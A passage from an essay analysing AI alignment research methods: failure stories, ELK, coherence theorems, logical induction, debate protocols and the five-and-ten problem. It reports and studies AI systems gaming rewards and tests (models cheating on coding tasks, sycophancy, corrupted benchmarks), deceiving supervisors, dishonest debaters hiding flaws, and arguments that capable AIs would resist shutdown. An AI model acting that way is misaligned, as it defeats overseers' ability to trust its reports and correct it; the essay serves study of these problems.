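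A made-up example shows what the correction changed. Suppose the search scores each manual by its length in bits plus the bits needed to correct its predictions, and a lower total is better. An entry explaining which atoms make up a person takes 1,000 bits. The atomic simulation already predicts the video perfectly, so the entry would only raise the total, and the search is certain to leave it out.

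The rougher model makes mistakes. If the manual explained which of the model's strange terms referred to people, the human team could use what they know about people to correct some of those mistakes. An entry that saved 3,000 bits this way would be included, and the failure would not happen. An entry that saved only 500 bits would still be left out. Christiano wrote that the revised story has "the same difficulty", but the failure is only possible in the revised story, whereas it was certain in the first.

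Worst-case research requires only that a failure be possible, so Christiano was entitled to keep his conclusion. Keeping a conclusion after repairing the argument for it isn't suspicious in itself. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a reviewer's questions exposed a gap, and Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired it the following year. But other mathematicians could check that repair line by line. Christiano's repair takes a few sentences, and he vouches for it by saying he has thought about it enough to believe that the failure "could actually happen". He adds that further detail might still reveal another contradiction.

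Christiano looked for a flaw in his own story, found one and published it, so the check was real. But it was weak, because the verdict on the algorithm stayed the same even though the story had become much less convincing. A rule that rejects a proposal for any plausible failure gives the same result when that failure becomes less likely, as long as it remains plausible.

The evidence of self-correction would be more convincing if Christiano had given up a failure story for good. All three failure stories in the essay survive, though three examples chosen to explain a method are a small sample. Christiano does allow himself to rule out stories by assumption. His example is the strategy-stealing assumption, which says roughly that people with aligned AI can copy whatever an unaligned AI would do to gain influence. The ELK report has a better example of self-correction. Several of Builder's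 proposals defeated the simplest version of the counterexample, and the report's authors became less sure that the problem was fundamentally hard.

### Turner, Demski and the abandoned methods

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout, objected in the comments on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* that Builder and Breaker push researchers into a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space". In Turner's example, developers first train a network to imitate human data, then reward it for approaching a diamond but not for approaching other objects. Breaker responds that the AI might come to want the reward itself and tamper with whatever produces it.

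Turner conjectured that this need not happen. After learning to imitate, the network probably has a concept of a diamond but no detailed knowledge of its own training. The first rewards could then strengthen behaviour based on that concept, and once that behaviour earned the reward, little pressure would remain to develop anything else. Turner admitted that this argument might be wrong, but objected that people who play the game rule out such training without testing it. They could take a network trained by imitation, identify the concepts behind its early decisions, and watch which of them the rewards strengthen.

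Turner also thought that Demski had conflated two tasks. If researchers had to commit to a scheme tomorrow, they should add up all their current doubts. But if they are deciding what to study next, a large doubt that an experiment could reduce is a reason to run the experiment.

Demski replied that Builder can answer an objection with probabilities. If Builder's argument needs at least one coin to come up heads, Breaker can object that they might all come up tails. With ten coins, the chance of that is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high if failure would be catastrophic. With billions of coins, the chance is small enough for Builder to ignore. When an assumption can be tested by experiment, Builder can test it next. Demski suspected that Turner had found a fault in how people play the game, namely that they treat counterexamples as knockdown arguments and forget to return to the proposals they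 set aside.

Turner largely accepted this. On reflection, Turner had been criticizing the game as Turner remembered people playing it, and did not know how Demski practised it. Turner also agreed that the complaint was mostly that experiments can resolve some of the uncertainty. By the end, both accepted that a properly played game leaves room for probabilities and tests.

Demski and Turner still disagreed about how much the tests would be worth. Demski admitted a bias against them, because it is hard to learn what lies over the next hill "by only checking things on this side". A large enough network might contain, by chance, one part that pursues reward and another that pursues diamonds, and training would then have to distinguish between them. Turner expected training to favour the diamond part because it is simpler. Demski said a simplicity measure that reliably ruled out AIs that model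 their own training would nearly solve the problem of hidden deception. As far as Demski knew, people had tried to find one and failed.

Shimi gives a general reason for sharing Demski's doubt. An AI that is very good at pursuing a goal steers the world into states that would otherwise be extremely improbable, so the average behaviour of present systems is a poor guide to what it will do. This is a good reason not to treat a reassuring experiment as final, but the experiment is still worth running. If the rewards in Turner's setup became attached to the training process even in a small network, researchers would learn that the conjecture was wrong without having to predict how more advanced systems will behave.

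Turner also pointed out that Breaker can raise the objection about reward against any training signal, even a hypothetical perfect one, and Demski did not really answer this. Turner granted that this doesn't make the objection less credible. But if it applies equally to the best and the worst proposals, researchers can't use it to decide which to pursue, and Shah's general story has the same problem.

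Turner was speaking from memory, and Christiano's own history suggests that researchers don't always abandon an approach because of failure stories. He spent years on iterated amplification, a plan in which AI assistants help people evaluate an AI's work, and the people and assistants together then train better assistants. He told Shah that he could probably always tell a story about how it might fail. By about 2016 he was already discussing how people who know only one of two languages could supervise a translation between them, which was a hard case for the plan. Yet until mid-2017 he thought the plan might work without many big changes. By early 2018 he had decided that it needed fundamentally new ingredients, but even in 2021 he did not think it was obvious that the approach couldn't work.

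Christiano evidently did not treat every failure story as a refutation. That is reassuring about his judgment, but it also means that his judgment, rather than the published rule, decided when he moved on. The charge that the method discards good proposals is therefore hard to test. A critic would need to find a proposal that researchers dropped because of a failure story and that later worked, but nobody will know whether a proposal works on very capable AI until such AI exists.

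### Failure stories and trained models

Researchers can at least compare the stories with what trained models do. Christiano acknowledged in 2021 that some of his stories involve networks no one would expect to see, such as one that simulates physics at a low level. He defended them by arguing that powerful models will probably take many kinds of steps, including some that resemble logical deduction or physical modelling. If an alignment method fails on a simple version of such thinking, he doubted it would succeed on a messier one.

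Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, demand that theory be tied much more closely to evidence. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics accuse it of endangering the world, so they have a stake in the outcome. They criticise *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI trained by anything like current methods will develop alien preferences and kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues reply that a theory that makes predictions about future superintelligence but none about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable". Biscuits that a colleague brings to the office might be poisoned, but nobody should believe they are without specific evidence.

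The biscuit argument works against a prediction. If millions of people use AI every day and rarely catch it plotting against them, that is some evidence against the view that training normally produces such plots. The argument has less force against ARC, which uses its stories to claim only that a training method fails to rule out a certain outcome. That claim can be true even if the outcome has never occurred. But good behaviour by today's models can hardly count against this weaker claim, so researchers can't use that behaviour to find out which of their stories they should drop.

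Bad behaviour by real models can be evidence for a story, and some of the simpler stories have done fairly well. In one version of his story about human feedback, Christiano imagined an AI that was supposed to design a computing cluster and instead corrupted the benchmarks people used to measure the cluster's performance. Barnett and colleagues discuss real cases, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks and ChatGPT becoming extremely sycophantic after an update. Claude Fable 5.2 also took shortcuts in peralice's small test. In each case a model did something that could earn approval without doing what people wanted, which is how Christiano's story begins.

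Later in his story, an AI secretly gathers influence and builds a convincing false picture of the world, and none of these cases comes close to that. Barnett and colleagues, who took the cases from Yudkowsky and Soares, argue that the behavior looks human rather than alien and that developers have made models much more controllable by finding and patching problems. They expect this progress to continue, because AI will pass through many stages in which it can resist control in some circumstances but can't take over.

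That hope is reasonable for failures that people can recognise. Users could see that ChatGPT was flattering them, so OpenAI could fix it. The human simulator in the ELK report does harm only when a plan fools everyone who looks at it, so a developer who waited for complaints would receive none. To look for that failure in a trained model, researchers would have to set up cases where they know the truth and the model's supervisors do not, then check whether the model gives the true answer or the one the supervisors would believe. Even then, Breaker could say that a more capable model would simulate a better-informed observer, as Breaker did when Builder proposed the same kind of test on paper.

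## Theorems: what a proof settles and what it leaves to judgment

People can argue about a failure story as long as anyone doubts that it is plausible. But once someone has proved a theorem, its conclusion follows from its assumptions, so a critic has to find a mistake in the proof or object to something other than the proof.

A theorem with a valid proof is often still open to other objections. Euclid proved that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. But if a pilot flies from the North Pole to the equator, follows the equator a quarter of the way round the Earth and flies back to the Pole, the route is a triangle with three right angles, which add up to 270. Euclid's proof is still valid, but it assumes a flat surface, and the Earth's is curved. A gardener marking out a flower bed can ignore the curve because it is negligible over such a small area.

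Someone reading a theorem about AI has to ask whether the proof is valid, whether the definitions capture what people meant, and whether the result bears on systems that anyone will build. A proof settles only the first question, and alignment theory has valid theorems that leave each of the other two open.

### Prices for mathematical claims

One problem that Soares and Fallenstein listed in 2014 was how an agent should handle mathematical facts it has not had time to work out. A group at MIRI answered much of it in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016). The paper opens with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Most people don't know whether this is true and would sensibly give it a probability of about 10%. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow that. If the claim is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does,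 and probability theory requires a claim to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. An ideal reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain of the digit too, without calculating anything.

Garrabrant and colleagues wanted rules for a reasoner that learns such facts gradually. They treat its probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. A slow process proves theorems one at a time. The traders are computer programs that use each day's prices to decide what to buy and sell.

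Suppose a program produces one number for each input. In a market where a share pays $1 if its statement is true, a share of "the output on input 7 is 0" sells for 60 cents and a share of "the output on input 7 is 1" sells for 70 cents. At most one of these statements can be true, so a trader who sells one share of each receives $1.30 and pays out at most $1, gaining at least 30 cents without running the program. If the shares for inputs 8, 9, 10 and so on are mispriced in the same way, the trader can make the same trade every day and its gains will grow without limit.

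A good reasoner should not keep losing money like this. Garrabrant and colleagues calculate what a trader's holdings would be worth in every outcome that the theorems proved so far do not rule out. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to work out each day's trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days so far.

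The main theorem is that an algorithm can meet this criterion. For any single trader, one can find prices at which it would not trade. The algorithm combines many traders into one, adds more each day, and sets prices that the combined trader can't exploit.

They also collected 17 properties that philosophers, logicians and computer scientists had wanted from a reasoner of this kind. They designed the algorithm to have only two of them, being computable and being hard to exploit, and proved that ten more follow. For example:

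- In the long run, the reasoner's probabilities become logically consistent.
- It learns to give about 10% to "this digit of pi is a 7" for digits it has no efficient way to predict.
- It comes to have accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs, without falling into paradoxes of self-reference.
- It expects its future beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones.

A reasoner should ideally approach certainty in a universal claim as it sees more and more of the examples, but this property had to be given up because no computable method can have it and also become logically consistent in the long run.

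The ten extra properties are good evidence that the definition captures something people meant by good reasoning. Some of them were proposed in 1950 or earlier, so nobody could have tailored those to this criterion, although Garrabrant and colleagues chose which properties to list.

The result is much less relevant to any system people could build. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". To stop traders from going too far into debt, it checks their holdings against every combination of true and false that the proved theorems still allow. With 300 undecided sentences, there can be 2^300 combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

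The guarantees also apply mainly to the long run. A market could misprice the first billion inputs in the example, lose $300 million to one trader and still meet the criterion, because that loss is finite. And the algorithm is only a method for forming beliefs, not for choosing actions or even for choosing which questions to think about.

### The missing condition in the coherence theorems

Many arguments about dangerous AI assume that an advanced system will maximise expected utility. Such a system acts as if it scores every outcome, weights the scores by probability and picks the action with the highest average. The usual reason for expecting this is that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility can be caught in what philosophers call a money pump, a series of trades that loses it money for nothing. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry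 to an apple, and will pay a cent for each improvement. If it starts with the apple, it will pay to swap it for the cherry, then for the banana, then for the apple again. It then has the fruit it started with and three cents less.

AI safety researchers often cited a family of "coherence theorems" as the general form of this argument. They said that any agent that doesn't act like an expected-utility maximiser is liable to follow a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off in some way it cares about and better off in none. They reasoned that advanced AIs would presumably avoid such strategies and so would maximise expected utility. They typically went on to argue that these AIs would probably gather resources and resist being shut down.

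In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley checked the theorems people had cited for the claim that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility, and concluded that none of them proves it.

| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | An agent acts like an expected-utility maximiser if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms | Any mention of dominated strategies |
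| Dutch book arguments | An agent will accept bets that are certain to lose money overall if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability | Any limit on its preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Any mention of preferences or losses |
| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids being dominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some suitable set of probabilities | A reason to expect complete and transitive preferences, which the theorem assumes |

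The dispute is mostly about completeness. An agent has complete preferences if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley's example of incomplete preferences is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone exactly indifferent between them would choose the egg if you added a dollar to it. A real person might still have no preference even with the extra dollar, and Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

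One money pump is aimed at agents with such gaps. The agent starts with the egg and is willing to swap it for the album because it prefers neither. It then swaps the album for the egg minus a dollar, for the same reason, and ends up with something worse than it started with.

But the agent's preferences didn't force it to make these swaps. It could follow a policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg, it would refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. Thornley showed that this policy protects an agent against every money pump for completeness and never makes it act against its preferences. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance what trades people will offer, and that it can predict its own later choices. An agent with gaps in its preferences doesn't maximise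 expected utility, so it seems an agent can avoid dominated strategies without being an expected utility maximiser.

A commenter thought Thornley's title was plainly wrong and offered a theorem to show it. Suppose an agent puts a price on every switch from one possible world to another. If no series of switches can return the agent to where it started with less money, then its preferences can't be circular, as they were with the fruit. The proof takes one line, because circular preferences would themselves create a money pump. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only circular preferences, not gaps. The commenter had already acknowledged that the theorem assumes complete preferences, since the agent has a price for every switch.

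The commenter then agreed that no theorem fitted Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem, but found the definition "pretty weird". The commenter argued that anyone who puts a theorem into English leaves out some of its assumptions, and that other people had already criticised the assumption that an AI has complete preferences. Thornley replied that the writers who paraphrased the theorems could easily have included the missing condition. By the end they agreed on the mathematics and disagreed only about whether those writers had made a serious mistake. Another reader, commenting on *There are no coherence theorems*, thought Thornley needed a more compelling case against completeness.

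Thornley seems right about the claim as people usually wrote it. The missing condition, completeness, matters because it is the one a sceptic would question. The cited theorems give no reason to think that advanced AIs will have complete preferences, but that doesn't show that their preferences will be incomplete. The commenter agreed that coherence theorems alone can't show that AI is dangerous, and thought people also needed to argue that AIs will have goals.

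Nobody in this dispute found an error in a proof. If Thornley is right, people dropped a condition when they paraphrased the theorems, and the mistake went uncorrected for more than a decade even though anyone could have looked up the originals. Outsiders can check a theorem, but that doesn't help much if none of them do. Still, once two people compared the exact statements, they settled the mathematical facts within a few comments. Christiano and his critics never reached that kind of agreement about what makes a failure story plausible.

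### Debate and the flaw nobody can find

AI safety via debate is a proposal for supervising AIs whose work is too complex for people to check. Two AIs argue about an answer in front of a human judge. If one AI has written a large program, the other might claim that a particular function gives the wrong result. They would then argue over smaller and smaller details until the judge only had to check, say, which version of a library the program uses.

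Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei introduced debate in 2018 and proved that a judge with limited computing power could reach correct verdicts on problems far too hard for it to solve alone, as long as both debaters played perfectly. The proof allowed the debaters unlimited computing power.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tried the method with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. They found several ways for a dishonest debater to cheat, and changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous claim and later pick whichever meaning was convenient. To counter this, they let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater, which didn't know how the debate had continued. But they found no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know the argument has a flaw but neither can find it.

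Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to have prime factors that nobody has found. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, because there are none below some number *X* and none above it. One of those two claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without making progress on factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. But they could construct less obvious versions for every physics question they had been studying. A debater defending a false answer keeps adding claims that together support it. Each claim sounds reasonable and has about an even chance of being true, so after enough of them, some are probably false.

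Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the error. The other 99% of the time, every step the judge checks is correct, just as it would be in an honest argument of the same length.

The 2018 theorem remained valid. Irving and others had noticed years earlier that perfect play might take more computing power than any debater had. The trials added evidence that this mattered in practice, because people arguing in ordinary language could often create this problem on purpose. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with their own resources.

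### What prover–estimator debate proves

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The other AI, the estimator, only gives a probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks one subclaim and states whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. It breaks that subclaim down, and the process repeats until a human can judge what is left.

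In each round, the protocol compares the estimator's probability for a claim with its probabilities for the parts of that claim. In the last round, it compares the estimator's probability with the human's judgment. The prover earns a reward proportional to the size of the error if it predicted the error's direction correctly, and loses that amount if it got the direction wrong.

Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw the same way again, the estimator will be off by about 0.01 at most. The prover gets almost no reward, because it can't find the flaw either.

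The theorem has one part for honest provers and another for all provers. Let *n* be the length of the question and ε a small number that measures how much imprecision the argument can tolerate.

If an honest prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable, then on nearly all questions its expected payoff is at least (1 − ε)/*n*, whatever the estimator does.

**A dishonest prover does badly.** For any prover, some estimator with not too much more computing power can hold its average payoff to at most

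(share of questions it answers correctly)/*n* + η

where η is an error that the estimator can shrink by using more computing power.

With ε = 0.1, an honest prover gets at least 0.9/*n*, while one that is right only 60% of the time gets at most about 0.6/*n*, so a prover does better by being right. The proof of the first part relies on the stakes rising every round, by a factor of 80 in this example. An estimator that lies early will eventually contradict itself or the human judge, and will then lose more than it gained.

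Stability is the assumption that small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the conclusion. More exactly, if every subclaim's probability changes by less than ε, the conclusion's probability must change by less than ε/2. With ε = 0.1, if every subclaim's probability changes by less than ten percentage points, the conclusion's must change by less than five.

An argument that needs all eleven of its steps to be true is unstable. If the estimator lowers the probability of each step from 100% to just over 90%, the probability that they are all true falls to about 31%. An argument that needs only a majority of eleven independent pieces of evidence to hold is stable, because the same change leaves the probability of its conclusion above 99.9%. A mathematical proof is usually like the first argument, while a scientific conclusion that rests on many separate studies may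 be like the second.

If an argument isn't stable, the protocol may fail to reward an honest prover, but a dishonest one still can't do well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. They make an exception for arguments that people have made stable by gathering many independent pieces of evidence for each claim. The protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent, and if it isn't, the protocol may no longer be safe.

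In 2020 it was a matter of opinion whether any set of rules could stop a debater from winning by hiding a flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since proved that such rules exist, with a limit on how much computing power the estimator needs. Whether the arguments people most need to check are stable is still a matter of opinion. Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to tell long honest arguments from long dishonest ones. The new protocol doesn't provide one for the hard cases, because an estimator can defeat an honest chain of eleven steps the same way it defeats a dishonest one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might handle chains separately, by requiring proofs that a computer can check.

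The limit on computing power is also weaker than it sounds. The computation the estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, though not with the length of the question. If we take the formulas at face value, set their unspecified constants to 1, and assume an argument whose full length is proportional to the question's, then setting ε to 0.1 requires about 80 subclaims per round and multiplies the estimator's computation by 2^160, or about 10^48. In return, the theory guarantees that a prover at the game's equilibrium answers more than 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly, only a little better than guessing. These figures are worst-case bounds, and a real estimator might do far better, but the theorem doesn't show that it would.

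The proof also doesn't provide a way to find the estimator in practice. Its construction consults the correct answers at every step, which nobody could do for questions that people can't answer. Ordinary training would have to find a good estimator without those answers.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested whether training leads models to debate truthfully. They trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model, one as prover and one as estimator, on multiple-choice questions about long passages, with larger models in place of the human judge. The trained models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information, rather than moving towards truthful debate. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models can learn through training, and they argue that the models' small size isn't the whole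 explanation.

Their experiment tests the right assumption but is weak evidence about more capable models. A billion parameters is tiny by current standards, and even before training, the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability. They also trained the estimator to match the judge's verdicts, whereas in the theory it loses whatever the prover wins.

Even a debate protocol that worked perfectly would not be enough to show that a system trained with it is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) says developers would also need good human input, some guarantee that training explores enough of the model's possible behaviour, and continued training while people use the system. Even then, the safety argument would cover only settings where no single mistake is disastrous.

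### When AI writes the proofs

A proof of a hard theorem used to be evidence that someone had understood something, as well as that the theorem was true. In October 2026, OpenAI released AI-written results on 372 open mathematical problems. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on a standard method of approximation is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computer science. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported that the proof came with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. But hardly anyone had understood any of the new proofs yet. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She compared the AI's proof to the work of someone on psychedelics and found much of it unclear.

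The following month, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second, without a break, would take more than 200 days.

These proofs are also cheap. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate very roughly that each OpenAI result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. Human mathematicians still care about proving results first. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof. But if anyone can buy a proof for a few hundred dollars, proving something difficult is much weaker evidence that a research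 group has any special insight.

AI will probably affect alignment theory unevenly, because it helps most with checking whether a proof is valid. An early version of the prover–estimator paper shows why that help is useful. Its main theorem had an error in how it defined stability, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues later corrected. Their acknowledgments thank the proof assistant Lean for exposing gaps in Irving's understanding of earlier versions of the proof.

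Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Four days after OpenAI's release, when Leech and colleagues wrote, 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Mathematicians had at least agreed on most of those problems beforehand, whereas alignment theorists have no agreed formal statement of what it means for an AI to be honest or to do what its users intend.

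It is easy to prove a useless statement. Suppose a researcher asks an AI to design a debate protocol and prove that it never rewards a dishonest prover. A protocol that never rewards anyone would meet that requirement, and Lean would accept the proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoided this by also requiring that an honest prover does well. Someone had to think of that requirement and must still judge whether it is reasonable to assume stability in order to meet it. As proofs become easier to produce, choosing what to prove will probably become the scarcer skill.

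Quick proofs could help with that choice too. Garrabrant and colleagues tested their criterion by working out which desired properties followed from it. A researcher with a new definition of honesty could now ask an AI to do the same, and to look for cases where the definition gives an absurd result. This might expose a bad definition in an afternoon instead of several years. According to Leech and colleagues, 78 of OpenAI's 372 results were counterexamples, so AI can refute general claims as well as prove them.

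A failed attempt would be harder to interpret. OpenAI's model produced its 372 results from about 4,000 major open problems, so it failed on roughly nine out of ten. Most questions about a new definition should be easier than those problems, but if an AI found neither a proof nor a counterexample, the researcher would have the same kind of evidence as a Builder whose proposal nobody has yet broken.

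## Deconfusion: how to tell that a confusion has been removed

Researchers can't choose a good theorem to prove about a subject they can't yet think about clearly. MIRI saw much of its work as getting past that stage, and called this deconfusion. *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (Nate Soares, 2018) defines it roughly as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, admitted that without this concept most of what MIRI did would look "inane".

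Soares's main example is infinity. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, since subtracting infinity from both sides seems to show that 8 equals 0. He thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. In the nineteenth century, Georg Cantor cleared this up by calling two collections the same size if all their members can be paired off with each other. If you add eight new members to the counting numbers, you can pair the new members with 1 to 8 and each old number with the number eight higher, so 8 plus infinity is the same infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity has no single answer, because removing infinitely many counting numbers can leave none, eight or infinitely many. Though he lacked Cantor's talent, Soares could think coherently about infinity by twenty because he had learned the concepts that mathematicians had worked out since 1700.

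Soares also cites Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with notes and diagrams about electricity and magnetism before James Clerk Maxwell expressed the same intuitions in a few equations. Archimedes did useful work in calculus about two thousand years before anyone could teach it as a method. In each case someone had mostly correct intuitions, and the field grew quickly once other people could use the ideas without first having the same intuitions. But Soares picked these cases knowing how they ended, and other researchers must have felt just as close to an insight that never came.

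### Solving, proving and explaining

Deconfusion would get people working on alignment to the point where they could ask their questions properly. Yudkowsky compares them to someone who has never heard of calculus or Newton's laws. An engineer can solve the problem of how much fuel a trip to the Moon needs, but that person couldn't properly ask the question.

Deconfusion also differs from proving a theorem, even when it produces one. Soares said logical induction excited him because he and his colleagues could now write down a theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical claims, which they couldn't do a few years earlier. No particular algorithm or proof was the source of his excitement. He complained that no AI journal or conference wants a paper announcing "we used to be confused about X, and now we can say Y", partly because Y usually sounds obvious once someone has said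 it. He apologised that his own papers explained poorly what had confused him. So a reader could check every proof in them and still miss the progress he thought they showed.

A clearer explanation passes on an understanding that somebody already has. For example, a good teacher can clear up a whole class's confusion about infinity without adding anything to Cantor's work.

Rice and Manheim separate deconfusion from two other aims that people often attribute to MIRI. One is a theory exact enough to build at least one safe agent from scratch, and the other is a theory exact enough to predict what any agent will do. Researchers seeking only deconfusion could succeed with a rough theory, or none, if they ended up much less confused. Deconfusion is easier to achieve than either of the other aims but much harder to check.

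### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give an example small enough to work through completely. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It knows its own program and the program of its universe, which simply pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of this form, where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10:

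if I take the $5, I get *x*; and if I take the $10, I get *y*

If the agent finds a proof in which *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5, which is surprising because the $10 is worth more.

The reason depends on two facts about logic. Logicians count "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false, so "if Paris is in Japan, then pigs can fly" is true. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

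1. Suppose P is provable. The agent eventually finds a proof, sees that 5 is more than 0, and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent took the $5 and got $5.
3. The second half is true as well, because the agent did not take the $10, and an "if" with a false condition is always true.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's own formal system can carry out this reasoning.
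5. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable, so the agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

An agent choosing between $5 and $10 takes the $5 because it has proved that the $10 would bring it nothing, and it can prove that only because it takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The argument sounds circular but is valid, so the agent can't correct its choice by thinking for longer.

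Writing the agent as a program exposed a mistake that is easy to miss in ordinary language. People understand the "would" in "work out what each action would lead to, then pick the best", but the program has only the logician's "if", which gives no information about choices the agent doesn't make. Using probabilities leads to a similar problem. To find the chance of getting $10 given that it takes the $10, an agent divides the chance that both happen by the chance that it takes the $10. If it already knows that it won't take the $10, it has to divide zero by zero.

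### Attempts to repair the agent

The program above is slightly biased because it takes the $10 by default and looks only for reasons to take the $5. A fairer agent would look for any proof about what both actions pay, starting with the shortest, and take the action that pays more according to that proof. It takes the $10 in this universe, where the genuine proof is very short. But if someone replaces the universe with a program that behaves identically and is harder to predict, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one stays about the same length, so the agent finds the spurious one first.

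No agent can be sure that its hardware will work. Including a little of this uncertainty, as people often suggest, stops the calculation from dividing by zero, but the answer can still be absurd. Suppose an agent takes the $10 only when a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits, and a damaged agent goes on to lose $100 in other ways. Taking the $10 then leads to an average loss of $90, so a healthy agent takes the $5.

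A more promising repair is to make the agent occasionally try each action, at moments it can't predict, and learn from the results. This works in many cases but fails when someone else can predict the agent, as when it applies for a job as a security guard and the interviewer can read its source code. A rare, random theft might be profitable, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it. But if the agent concludes that theft is profitable and plans to steal, the interviewer will see the plan and not hire it.

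Later discussions haven't produced an agreed answer. A commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* noticed that the proposed solution works by hiding the agent's source code from the system that searches for proofs. That brings back the barrier between the agent and its world that the problem was meant to do without. A commenter on *demons from the 5 and 10verse* believes that logical induction has already solved the problem, because a market that no trader can exploit can't repeat the same mistake forever. This seems too quick, because a bet on what the agent gets if it takes the $10 is settled only if the agent takes the $10. If it always takes the $5, a trader who is wrong about the $10 never loses money. In *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a reader doubts that the original proof is valid, though a proof checker could settle that.

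The formal version removed one confusion, since anyone who has followed the proof can see that the logician's "if" is the wrong tool for comparing actions. It also named a second confusion, about what should replace that "if" for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, and this remains in dispute. Demski and Garrabrant considered the possibility that there is no correct answer, and that agents just invent their ideas of what would have happened. They replied that this would still leave a mystery, because people do somehow manage to take the $10.

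### *Embedded Agency* as a larger case

Demski and Garrabrant's survey has two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, much as Solomonoff's ideal predictor is outside its environment, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Demski and Garrabrant feel that they understand Alexei, because Marcus Hutter's AIXI extends Solomonoff's theory from predicting to choosing actions. They want to understand Emmy equally well, and divide what puzzles them into four overlapping problems:

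- **Decision theory** asks how Emmy can compare actions when she will only ever take one of them, as in the five-and-ten problem.
- **Embedded world-models** asks how she can reason about a world too big to fit in her head. Her beliefs are also part of that world, so she can be like someone mapping a road whose builders will look at the map and then build something different.
- **Robust delegation** asks how she can hand her goals to a successor that is much more intelligent than she is.
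- **Subsystem alignment** asks how she can keep her own parts from working against her. If she wants to save the world and sets one part of herself to making money, it may suggest plans that make money by destroying the world.

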